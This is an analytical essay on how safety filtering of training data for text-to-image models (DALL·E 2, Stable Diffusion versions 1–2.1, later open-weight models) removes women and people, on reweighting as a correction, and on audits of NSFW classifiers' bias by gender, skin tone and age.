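The post calls this side effect unexpected, but OpenAI had written in its March 2022 footnote that filtering "itself can introduce harmful biases". It may have already seen the results by then, or it may have expected other kinds of bias. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), written when only about 400 people had access to DALL·E 2, reported that removing sexual content had led to fewer images of women. OpenAI had filtered this content partly because it could disproportionately harm women, but Vox pointed out that drawing fewer women also harms them, by erasing them.

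### What the captions show

OpenAI measured how much the filters had changed the dataset by counting how often certain words, including "parent", "woman" and "kid", appeared in the images' captions before and after filtering. A few grids of pictures can't establish the size of such a change. The filters used only the images, but every image had a caption. Counting the words across hundreds of millions of captions took a few minutes on OpenAI's computers.

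The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI doesn't spell out whether it means the number of occurrences or their share of all captions. The distinction doesn't affect the balance between the two words, because both are measured in the same way:

(1 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.06) = 0.86 / 0.94 ≈ 0.915

Filtering reduced how often "woman" occurred relative to "man" by about 9%. If women and men had each made up half the people in the dataset, and the word counts had accurately reflected their numbers, the share of women would have fallen from 50% to about 48%.

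A 9% drop in the ratio of women to men is far too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. If the unfiltered model drew 20 women in every 100 pictures for "a ceo", a filtered model that simply reproduced that drop would have drawn about 19. But the filtered model drew "almost exclusively" men, which suggests a number closer to two or three.

Several things could account for the gap. The word counts are averages over the whole dataset, and the filters may have removed a larger share of women from pictures of executives than from other pictures. Many captions for pictures of women also don't contain the word "woman", because they give a name or call the person a bride, an actress or a director. Chance may also have played a part, since OpenAI describes only one model of each kind and presumably chose "a ceo" as its example because the difference was striking.

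Guidance, the technique that exaggerates what a prompt adds to a picture, is another possible explanation. Nichol and colleagues saw it strengthen the tendency of GLIDE (filtered) to draw churches, and Ramesh and colleagues found that stronger guidance makes GLIDE's pictures for the same prompt more alike. Guidance could turn a small loss of women into a large one if the filters had removed women from pictures of executives more often than from pictures in general. If the filters had removed women evenly from all kinds of pictures, the model's predictions with and without the prompt would have moved in the same direction by a similar amount, and guidance would have had little extra to exaggerate. Counting how often "woman" appears in captions that also mention a CEO would have been a first step in checking this.

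The effect may also have been weaker in DALL·E 2 than in the two GLIDE models. In DALL·E 2, the prior determines much of the content before the decoder starts, so guiding the decoder changes the content less. Ramesh and colleagues showed people grids of pictures from both designs. People judged the grids from the better of the DALL·E 2 design's two versions more varied about 70% of the time. This comparison measured general variety, and nobody counted the women and men in the pictures.

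### Two explanations for the missing women

OpenAI suggested two causes, and both may have contributed. Even if the dataset contained as many women as men, it may have shown women more often in sexualised contexts, so a filter for sexual content would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased by how OpenAI built them or defined the categories.

A hypothetical example shows that either cause alone could produce the numbers. In it, the caption figures stand in for the shares of pictures removed, and the filter catches every explicit picture.

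| | Explicit pictures among those of men / women | Harmless pictures wrongly removed, men / women | All pictures removed, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the women's pictures are explicit | 2% / 10.4% | 4% / 4% | 6% / 14% |
| The filter misjudges women more often | 2% / 2% | 4% / 12.2% | 6% / 14% |

The two cases would produce identical caption counts but remove different pictures. About three-quarters of the removed pictures of women are explicit in the upper row, compared with only one in seven in the lower row. Someone with access to the data could look through a few hundred removed pictures to see which case is closer to the truth, but OpenAI reports no such check.

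The right solution depends on why the filter removes more images of women. If it misjudges harmless pictures of women, better training examples should help. If more of the explicit pictures show women, even a perfect filter will remove more women than men, and the developer has to restore the balance in some other way.

Some evidence from outside OpenAI supports the biased classifier explanation. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) found that three widely used classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They didn't test OpenAI's filters. In its system card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI still named both causes and did not say which was more important.

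### Giving some pictures more weight

OpenAI could correct the imbalance without knowing its cause. It kept the filtered dataset but reweighted it, giving some images more influence in training so that the mix would be closer to that of the unfiltered dataset.

OpenAI explains the idea with a dataset that contains equal numbers of cats and dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. If there were 200 of each, 100 cats and 50 dogs remain, so a generator trained on them would probably draw too many cats. If the training program doubles the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) for every dog, the 50 dogs have as much influence as 100.

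For real images, nobody can list all the categories that a filter might have affected. OpenAI therefore needed a way to calculate a weight for each image without naming categories. Let p(x) be how common images like x are in the unfiltered dataset, q(x) how common they are in the filtered one, and ℓ(x) the loss on x. Ordinary training on the filtered data minimises the average of ℓ(x) under q. If the program first multiplies each loss by the weight w(x) = p(x) / q(x), then q cancels out:

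Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · ℓ(x)

The right-hand side is the average loss over the unfiltered dataset. In principle, the model learns from the filtered images as if it were training on the original mix.

Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for a photograph, so OpenAI used an approach similar to one from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. Choi's team had a large, biased collection of images and a smaller one with a better mix, and they trained a classifier to predict which collection an image came from. The classifier's probabilities are enough to calculate the ratio without knowing p or q.

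To see why, suppose a program draws half its images from the unfiltered dataset and half from the filtered one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given image x came from the unfiltered dataset is

P(unfiltered | x) = ½p(x) / (½p(x) + ½q(x)) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The probability that it came from the filtered dataset is q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Dividing one by the other removes the shared denominator:

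P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x) = p(x) / q(x) = w(x)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the numbers of images from the two datasets were unequal, the formula would need a correction factor, which Choi and colleagues include in their version.

For the cats and dogs, the calculation looks like this:

| | Share before filtering, p | Share after filtering, q | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Photos kept | Photos × weight |
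|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 100 | 75 |
| Dogs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 50 | 75 |

A dog counts twice as much as a cat, as in OpenAI's simpler version, and the two groups now have equal influence.

The weight can also be written in terms of what the filter did. If the filter keeps a share K of all images and a share k(x) of the images like x, then q(x) = p(x) · k(x) / K, and so

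w(x) = K / k(x)

The filter in the example keeps 37.5% of all photos and 25% of dog photos, which again gives dog photos a weight of 1.5. OpenAI's filters kept about 95% of all images, so an image would get a weight of 4 if the filters had kept only about 24% of images of its kind. Most images of women would need a much smaller weight. Judging by the caption counts, the average image with "woman" in its caption would need a weight only about 9% higher than that of the average image with "man".

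### Why the classifier must not be too good

A classifier that reproduced the filter's decisions perfectly would be useless here, although a more accurate classifier normally gives more accurate weights. The filter makes a definite decision about each image, so a perfect classifier would recognise every image in the filtered dataset as one that the filter always keeps. Then k(x) would be 1 for all of them, and they would all get the same weight, K.

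In the example, suppose the filter removes every animal whose teeth are visible, which is half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. A classifier that learned this rule would give each of the 150 remaining photos the same weight, 0.375, because none of them shows teeth. Cats would still outnumber dogs two to one. A classifier that can only distinguish cats from dogs would produce the useful weights, 0.75 for cats and 1.5 for dogs, because it would group the remaining dogs with the removed ones.

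A classifier can also be too weak. If it couldn't distinguish cats from dogs, it would again give every photo the same weight, this time 1. OpenAI wanted a classifier in between, one that could pick up broad categories affected by the filters without predicting confidently whether they would remove a particular image. It chose a linear probe, the simplest kind, on a small CLIP model. Such a probe can pick up a difference like that between cats and dogs more easily than a complicated rule about teeth. If it uses the standard formula for turning its weighted sum t into a probability, the image's weight is eᵗ. A sum of 0 gives a weight of 1, and a sum of about 1.39 gives a weight of 4.

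The corrections this method can make therefore depend on CLIP. If CLIP's embeddings separate women from men clearly, the probe can detect that the filters removed more images of women, but it can't correct the loss of a group that the embeddings hardly distinguish. OpenAI doesn't say how it decided that this probe was weak enough, or whether it tried others.

An error in a probability also matters more the closer the probability is to 1. A probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4, but 0.9 gives a weight of 9. Choi and colleagues recommend checking on separate images that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the images it gives a 0.8 probability of coming from a dataset do come from that dataset.

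Reweighting could also partly undo the filters. It gives the highest weights to the images that most resemble the removed ones, and some of these will be violent or sexual images that the filters missed. In the earlier invented example, one in every 9,500 remaining images was violent. If each of those images had a weight of 4 and most others a weight near 1, they would have about as much influence as if one image in 2,400 were violent. OpenAI reports no test of whether the reweighted model drew more graphic pictures than the filtered model did.

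### Did the correction work?

OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the new weights. The model then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier. The post gives no numbers, so it isn't clear how many women the corrected model drew for "a ceo".

The caption counts are more precise but measure something narrower. OpenAI counted the words again, this time multiplying each occurrence by its image's weight, so "woman" in the caption of an image with a weight of 1.2 counted as 1.2 occurrences.

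Reweighting reduced the filters' effect on the frequency of most words OpenAI checked. For "man" and "woman", the post gives the reductions after reweighting as 1% and −1%, compared with 14% and 6% before. The earlier figures are in the wrong order, since the 14% belonged to "woman". The new ones are probably swapped too, which would make "woman" 1% less frequent than before filtering and "man" 1% more frequent. Either way, the ratio of the two words was within about 2% of its original value, compared with a gap of about 9% before reweighting.

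This is a fairly good test of the weights, because the classifier that produced them used only images and the test used only captions. But it tests only the dataset. A 9% change in the captions had accompanied a much larger change in the pictures of chief executives, so a 2% gap in the captions doesn't guarantee a small gap in the images the model generates. OpenAI calls the word counts a proxy. Its staff picked the handful of words counted, and the post gives figures for only two of them and none for race, skin tone or age.

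A word count can also miss changes in how a group looks. Creţu and colleagues found that filters that remove pictures of children also affected pictures generated for the prompts "woman" and "mother". CISPA, a German research centre, reports that models trained on unfiltered data often generated pictures of mothers with babies. After filtering, the babies disappeared, as intended, but the mothers also looked noticeably older. Reweighting might restore the old frequency of the word "mother" without restoring the younger mothers, if most of them had been in the removed pictures.

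### What reweighting can't restore

The method of Choi and colleagues assumes that every kind of image in the better collection also occurs in the biased one. Filtering deliberately breaks this assumption. If a filter removes every image of a certain kind, none remain to be given a higher weight. That is desirable for graphic violence. But if the filters had removed every photograph of surgery because of the blood, the classifier might have raised the weights of the remaining hospital images, and the model would have learned more about corridors and waiting rooms but still nothing about operations.

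Reweighting also aims only to restore the original mix of images. The unfiltered model already produced more images of men than women for the prompt "a ceo", so even a perfect correction would return the filtered model to that imbalance. OpenAI called fixing biases in the original dataset "a difficult sociotechnical task" and said it was beyond the scope of the post.

OpenAI tried another approach to those biases in the same year. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique for prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI applied the technique at the level of the whole system when a user entered such a prompt, and the announcement mentions no change to the training data. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

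## Stable Diffusion: nudity was filtered, violence was not, and people disappeared

OpenAI could change how DALL·E 2 handled prompts because every request ran through its servers. Stability AI, a London start-up, gave up that control in August 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion's weights for anyone to download. Version 1 was trained on LAION-2B-en, the 2.3 billion pairs of images and English captions in LAION-5B, and then on subsets chosen for high resolution and attractive images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues) notes that Stable Diffusion's developers kept the images LAION had tagged as inappropriate. The main safeguard was an output filter that came with the code.

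### The output filter in version 1

The filter uses CLIP embeddings to compare each finished picture with a fixed list of 17 concepts. Every concept has its own threshold. If v is the picture's embedding, cᵢ the embedding of concept i and tᵢ its threshold, the filter blocks the picture when

cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for at least one i from 1 to 17

and the user gets a black image instead.

Separate thresholds are useful because harmless pictures can score higher against some concepts than others. If they typically score 0.15 against one concept and 0.21 against another, a shared threshold of 0.2 would block many harmless pictures because of the second concept, and a threshold of 0.25 might miss real matches with the first.

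A longer list also produces more false positives, because a single match blocks a picture. If each concept wrongly matched 0.2% of harmless pictures, and no picture matched two concepts, the filter would block 3.4% of harmless pictures.

Javier Rando and four colleagues reported in October 2022 that all 17 of the filter's concepts were sexual. It would therefore block a picture of a shooting only by mistake. The filter's model card, which Replicate's *stable diffusion safety checker* reproduces, repeats the CLIP developers' warning that errors can differ by race and gender.

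### Q16, a classifier for violence and other disturbing content

Q16, the classifier that LAION used to tag disturbing content, could already detect violence. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced it. The name comes from Question 16 of a questionnaire for people who publish datasets, which asks whether anything in the data might offend, threaten or upset someone viewing it.

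Q16 uses a technique called prompt-tuning, which combines searching with words and training on examples. It starts with two sentences, "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative", which CLIP's text encoder turns into embeddings. Training then adjusts the two embeddings to separate a set of labelled images as well as possible, while CLIP itself stays frozen. The adjusted embeddings no longer correspond to any sentence a person could type.

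The finished classifier flags an image if its embedding x is closer to the negative embedding z₋ than to the positive one z₊. If all three have length 1, this is the same as

x · (z₋ − z₊) > 0

The left side is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's embedding, so Q16 works much like a linear probe. But its training starts from sentences that already reflect some of what CLIP has learned about good and bad, so it needs few examples. Its accuracy rose above 90% with only 60 labelled images.

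The labels came from a database of 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated for how moral their content was. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 images with low ratings as inappropriate examples and the 712 with high ratings as acceptable ones. The best version of Q16 classified 96.3% of held-out images correctly, compared with 85% for the best classifier without CLIP. Both figures exclude the images with middling ratings, which make up 43% of the database and are probably the hardest to classify.

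The researchers then ran a version of Q16 trained on more extreme examples over ImageNet. It flagged 40,501 images, about 3% of the dataset. These included a blood-stained bathtub and several Nazi symbols, which the dataset's labels didn't mention. But the most frequent categories were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and the classifier also flagged hundreds of images of ticks and spiders. Schramowski and colleagues meant Q16 to help people document a dataset and did not advise removing everything it flagged.

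Weapons, violence and murder were among the most common subjects of the LAION-5B images that Q16 flagged, although Schuhmann and colleagues warn that Q16 may also flag Halloween costumes, films and comics. The data they list for each image include an NSFW score but no Q16 score, so removing violence would probably have taken developers more work than removing nudity.

### How often version 1 drew violence

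Schramowski, Brack and their team built a set of test prompts called I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") to measure what Stable Diffusion produced without its output filter. They took the prompts from Lexica, a website that collects real users' Stable Diffusion prompts and the resulting images. They searched it with 26 terms covering seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content, and kept up to 250 results per term. This left 4,703 different prompts.

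The team generated ten images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. It counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet, a nudity detector, flagged it. Of the images for violence prompts, 43% counted as inappropriate, compared with 35% for sexual prompts and 39% overall. The output filter covered sexual content but not violence, which was at least as big a problem in this test.

The 43% is too high, because Q16 flags many harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly the level that remained under their strongest countermeasure, which was 14% for violence prompts. If the classifiers caught every inappropriate image and wrongly flagged 14% of the others, the true share p would satisfy

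p + 0.14 · (1 − p) = 0.43

which gives p ≈ 0.34. So about a third of the images were probably inappropriate. The prompts came from searches for disturbing content, so the share in everyday use must have been much lower.

A list of forbidden words would not have helped much, because an automatic text-rating tool rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. One prompt, "the four horsewomen of the apocalypse", produced inappropriate images 80% of the time.

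The countermeasure, safe latent diffusion, extends guidance. At each step of drawing, the model makes an additional prediction for a text that lists unwanted concepts, including violence, blood, weapons and cruelty, and the program steers the picture away from that prediction. A strong setting cut the rate for violence prompts from 43% to 17% and the rate for sexual prompts from 35% to 9%.

This method works only if the model has learned to represent violence. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advised against removing all inappropriate images from training data, the opposite of OpenAI's approach with DALL·E 2. Their advice makes sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it is less convincing for a model that anyone can download, because users can disable the steering as easily as the output filter.

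### Version 2.0 and the punsafe score

Stability AI filtered the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022, using LAION's NSFW classifier. The classifier gives each image a "punsafe" score between 0 and 1, presumably short for the probability that the image is unsafe. In its model card for the base version, Stability AI describes the data as "filtered for explicit pornographic material" with punsafe at 0.1. Training kept only images that scored below 0.1.

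The classifier had no category for violence. Schuhmann and colleagues collected about 682,000 training examples in five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" (sexual drawings in a Japanese style) and "sexy". They treated the first two as safe and the other three as NSFW. A battlefield photograph would have been closest to "neutral", and a gory comic closest to "drawing".

In the model card for Stable Diffusion 2.1, reproduced in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, Stability AI acknowledges that the LAION-5B dataset contains "adult, violent and sexual content" and names the NSFW classifier as a partial remedy. The card's other measure against violence is a rule for users, which lists "representations of egregious violence and gore" among the misuses of the model.

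Stability AI also seems to have stopped relying on the output filter. The history of its version 2.0 repository, *stable-diffusion-2*, contains a change labelled "disable safety checker".

### Why people disappeared

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the new dataset improved the model's pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. But the NSFW filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company published no figures, so it is unclear what share of the pictures of people the filter removed.

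One likely cause is the "sexy" category, which contributed about 38,000 examples to the NSFW side of the training data. Many of them presumably showed people who were lightly dressed but not naked. A classifier trained on such examples will give higher NSFW scores to beach photographs, swimwear catalogues and perhaps fashion pictures in general. NSFW classifiers also tend to misclassify images of women more often than images of men, so the filter may have removed women disproportionately.

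The threshold was also stricter than it looks. A score of 0.1 seems to mean that an image has a 10% chance of being NSFW, but this would be true only for data with the same mix as the training examples, about 40% of which were NSFW. In LAION-5B the share was about 3%. The ratio of NSFW to safe images was therefore about 22 times lower, and the odds for any given score have to be divided by 22:

| punsafe score | Odds in the classifier's training mix | Odds in LAION-5B | Chance that the image is NSFW |
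|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 195 | 0.5% |
| 0.98 | 49 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |

By this estimate, Stability AI removed images with as little as a 1 in 200 chance of being NSFW. The percentages are rough because they assume that the final classifier learned from this mix of examples and that its scores were accurate for that mix, and LAION doesn't report either.

A low threshold can still leave most of a dataset intact. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes filtering LAION-Pop, a much smaller subset of LAION-5B, at a threshold of 0.2, and more than 90% of the images scored below that. But a filter that keeps 90% of a dataset can still remove a large share of its pictures of people. If 30% of the images show people, and nearly all of the 10% that the filter removes are pictures of people, then about a third of the pictures of people are gone.

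Version 2 also replaced OpenAI's CLIP, which version 1 used to interpret prompts, with OpenCLIP, a model trained on LAION's data. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, blamed this switch for the new model's trouble with celebrities and the styles of particular artists, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He said that OpenAI's data had contained many celebrities and artists and that LAION's did not. Some of the complaints about people in version 2.0 may therefore have been unrelated to nudity filtering.

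### What version 2.1 changed

Stability AI released version 2.1 in December 2022, weeks after 2.0. It trained the existing model further, first for 55,000 steps on data filtered at the old threshold and then for 155,000 steps with punsafe raised to 0.98. The new threshold removed only images that the classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe. The company said the filter still removed adult content but with fewer false positives.

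The two model cards list about 1.9 million training steps in total, about 8% of which used the looser filter. This supports the view, held by both Mostaque and OpenAI, that missing material is easy to add later.

Stability AI reported that version 2.1 rendered anatomy and hands better and could once again produce "fantastic images of people", but it published no measurements. It still warned in the model card that faces and people in general might not come out properly, although this sentence may have been left over from an earlier version. Because 2.0 and 2.1 share a text encoder, the improvement suggests that the filter had caused at least part of the problem, but the additional training could also have helped by itself.

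Loosening the filter probably also brought back some sexual images. The new setting kept images that scored 0.8 or 0.9, and some of those were NSFW. By the estimate above, about 31% of the images that scored 0.98 were harmless. Creţu and colleagues report that researchers later generated sexually explicit images with version 2.1.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) concludes that for its next model, SDXL, released in July 2023, Stability AI appears to have returned to training on NSFW images after the backlash, though SDXL's technical report gave no details. Of the three generations, version 2, which was trained on filtered data, was used least for NSFW content. This suggests that filtering works, but people may also have avoided version 2 because they disliked its other changes.

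### Users' complaints and the company's reason

Some users accused Stability AI of censorship and restricting artistic freedom. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators argued that nothing stops artists from painting whatever they want with a brush.

Mostaque said that the aim was to prevent child abuse, not to censor sexual images as such. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote on Discord. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) describes the same choice. A text-to-image model can combine things it has only seen separately, so a developer who wants to prevent sexual images of children has to remove either children or sexual content from the training data, as well as any illegal images.

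This reasoning helps explain why Stability AI filtered nudity and left violence alone. It applies to a harm that the company could not tolerate at all and could not control once people had the weights. Violent pictures are often legal, and artists, historians and game designers want them. Clothed adults disappeared because the classifier and its threshold were too crude, not because the reasoning required removing them.

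### Removing children instead

The other option was to remove images of children and keep the sexual ones. Creţu and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, tested how well this would work. They chose to filter children because "a person under 18" is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct.

They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children, including face-based age estimators, keyword lists and models that answer questions about an image. People had labelled about 10,000 images from CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images, and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of web images with faces. The table shows the method that found the most children for each type of input.

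| Dataset | What the method examined | Images of children found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

No method found all the children, and the last few percentage points of recall required many more false positives or much slower processing. On CC3M, examining the captions as well as the images raised recall by 6 points but more than tripled the false-positive rate. Only about a third of the images that this method flagged showed a child. The best method for LAION-Face would have taken 7.5 seconds per image, so the team used the CC3M method instead, which found 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face.

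The team estimates that filtering left at least 9,800 images of children in CC3M (roughly 0.6% of the filtered dataset) and about 519,000 in LAION-Face (roughly 2%).

Creţu and colleagues measured the effect of this remainder by training image generators on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset with the same settings. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested a harmless substitute, pictures of children wearing glasses, and asked people to judge the results. The small remainder weakened the protection considerably. They conclude that current filters of this kind offer limited protection when a company keeps the model's weights private and none when it releases them.

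The filter also made the models less general. For example, they became worse at generating playgrounds, because most playground photographs include children. The results suggest that Stability AI could not have solved the problem by removing children instead without making its models less general. They don't establish that removing sexual content, as Stability AI did, works better, because the team did not test that option.

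### What open-weight developers filter now

Many companies now release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It is hard to establish whether these developers filter violence. *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers of text-to-image models usually don't disclose detailed information about their training data. Its researchers still used LAION's NSFW score in 2026, so their filter didn't cover violence either.

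The models' outputs give some indirect evidence of what developers filter. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of images that a safety classifier judged unsafe rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed flat. The researchers take this as a sign that developers filter NSFW content and leave other categories largely alone.

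This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Newer models follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically, so they would produce more recognisable violence or self-harm even if nobody had changed the filters. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some developers aimed to prevent only illegal content. A broader classifier will label such a model unsafe even if it meets its developer's own standard. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image models.

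The same team ran an experiment that helps predict what a violence filter would achieve. It trained one model on 7.9 million images, 1.2% of which a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe, and another of the same type without the flagged images. Each model then generated images for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce unsafe content.

| Category | Share of the flagged training images | Unsafe pictures, unfiltered model | Unsafe pictures, filtered model | Reduction |
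|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 4.54% | 2.71% | 40% |
| Other sexual content | 13.7% | 3.20% | 2.39% | 25% |
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | 3.72% | 2.92% | 22% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 5.47% | 4.98% | 9% |

Filtering worked much better for nudity than for violence, where the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that models can assemble unsafe pictures from harmless parts, and this seems especially easy for violence. A model trained on pictures of knives, red liquid and people lying on the ground has learned most of the parts of a murder scene, whereas a naked body is harder to infer from pictures of clothed ones.

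Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that guns almost vanished from pictures of a "military protest". OpenAI had filtered out about four times as large a share of its data, and its prompt didn't ask for a gun, whereas most of the prompts in this experiment deliberately asked for unsafe content. For the 1,000 safe prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe whether or not the training data had been filtered.

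How much a filter removes also depends on the classifier. The experiment's classifier flagged 1.2% of the images as unsafe, while LlamaGuard flagged 12.8% of the same images. The team also trained a model only on images that four classifiers all labeled safe. It still produced unsafe pictures for 13.6% of the prompts, compared with 16.6% for the model trained with the ordinary filter and 20.6% for the one trained without a filter.

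Standard measures of image quality showed no loss from filtering. They might not have revealed the problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0 either, because they don't track how many people a model draws or how well it draws them.

Later training can undo much of the benefit of filtering. The team continued training both models on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers considered safe. The share of unsafe pictures rose to 25.3% for the filtered model and 26.6% for the unfiltered one, so the gap shrank from 4 percentage points to 1.3. Users of open-weight models often fine-tune them this way to get a particular style, and they can unintentionally weaken the original developer's filtering.

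## An audit of three NSFW classifiers by gender, skin tone and age

Stability AI published no figures on who appeared in the pictures its NSFW filter removed, but the classifier behind the filter was public, so outsiders could test it. In 2024, Leu and colleagues ran it and two other NSFW classifiers on harmless photographs and counted the false positives by gender, skin tone and age. In one dataset, the classifier Stability AI used wrongly flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men.

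### The classifiers and the photographs

Two of the three classifiers, LAION's NSFW classifier and the filter that came with version 1 of Stable Diffusion, use CLIP embeddings. The Stable Diffusion filter (the "distance filter" below) measures how close a picture is to 17 concepts. The third classifier is a convolutional network, an older kind of image classifier that works directly on the pixels. It had served as a filter for RedCaps, a dataset of captioned images.

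The audit counted an image as flagged by LAION's classifier if it scored above 0.7. For the convolutional network, the audit required a score above 0.7 in the category "porn" and ignored a separate category, "sexy". LAION had trained its classifier to treat "sexy" images as NSFW, so the classifier was bound to flag more pictures of lightly dressed people than the network did.

The photographs of people came from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), a set of about 3 million captioned images collected automatically from the web, and MSCOCO, which contains everyday scenes. Human annotators had already labeled the perceived gender and skin tone of people in thousands of these images, and for GCC also their perceived age. Leu and colleagues kept only images in which everyone had the same label for the attribute being compared, which left 11,106 from GCC and 11,628 from MSCOCO for the gender comparison.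 As a control, they added 11,685 images from PASS, the dataset without people. They assumed that all the photographs were safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

### Women and men

| Wrongly flagged | PASS, no people | GCC, all | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.09% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's classifier | 0.01% | 7.5% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
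| Distance filter | 1.1% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's classifier misclassified one of 11,685 images without people and 834 of the 11,106 GCC images with people. Testing it only on landscapes and objects would have missed nearly all of these errors.

It flagged women about 28 times as often as men in GCC and about six times as often in MSCOCO. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Many of the few men the classifiers flagged had features that people associate with femininity or gender nonconformity.

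Some of the flags in GCC may have been correct by LAION's definition. Leu and colleagues suggest that GCC contains more NSFW-like images because its creators collected it less strictly, and they mention that some images were more sexually explicit in tone. If web pictures of women more often show swimwear or lingerie, part of the gap comes from the pictures rather than the classifier. MSCOCO is therefore a better test of the classifier, and the gap there was smaller but still large.

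The distance filter treated women and men almost equally. In MSCOCO, it flagged 45 of 3,611 pictures of women and 99 of 8,017 pictures of men, about 1.2% of each. In GCC, the gap was 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to be chance but small compared with the gap of almost 18 points for LAION's classifier.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives the convolutional network's error rate on PASS as 0.397%, but 10 errors in 11,685 images is 0.086%, the figure used in the table above. Leu and colleagues conclude from the printed rates that the network does about as well on MSCOCO as on images without people. By the raw counts, its error rate was five times as high on MSCOCO. For LAION's classifier, the rates for women and men in GCC work out to about 795 errors, not 834. If the 39 missing errors were all pictures of men, the men's rate would be 1.2%, which would hardly change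 the result.

### What the filter would do to a dataset

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmless pictures of women and 1,000 of men. At the GCC rates, LAION's classifier would remove 185 of the women and 7 of the men. The share of women would fall from 50% to

815 / (815 + 993) ≈ 45%

The ratio of women to men would fall by 18%, about twice the drop that OpenAI's caption counts imply for DALL·E 2. At the MSCOCO rates, women would still make up 49% of the pictures, so the damage depends heavily on the kind of photographs in a dataset.

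Most datasets start with fewer women than men. In the GCC sample, the filter would reduce the share of women from 36% to 32%, raising the number of men per woman from 1.75 to 2.1.

### Skin tone and age

The audit also found more false positives for people with lighter skin and, in most comparisons, for younger people. The table gives the rates for GCC, with the number of images in each group.

| Wrongly flagged | Lighter skin (8,607) | Darker skin (1,048) | Age 0–14 (745) | Age 15–29 (2,535) | Age 30–64 (2,980) | Age 65+ (223) |
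|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LAION's classifier | 8.4% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Distance filter | 5.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% |

The rates for darker skin are based on very few errors: one by the convolutional network, 20 by LAION's classifier and 17 by the distance filter. Leu and colleagues urge caution because the dataset contains eight times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin. Still, the true rate behind 20 errors in 1,048 pictures is probably between 1% and 3%, far below the 8.4% for lighter skin. All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often in MSCOCO, where the rates for LAION's classifier were 2.4% for lighter skin and 1.2% for darker skin.

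The paper doesn't report the skin-tone results separately for women and men, so gender could explain part of this gap. But for gender to explain the whole gap for LAION's classifier in GCC, women would have to make up about 43% of the lighter-skinned group and 7% of the darker-skinned one, which seems unlikely.

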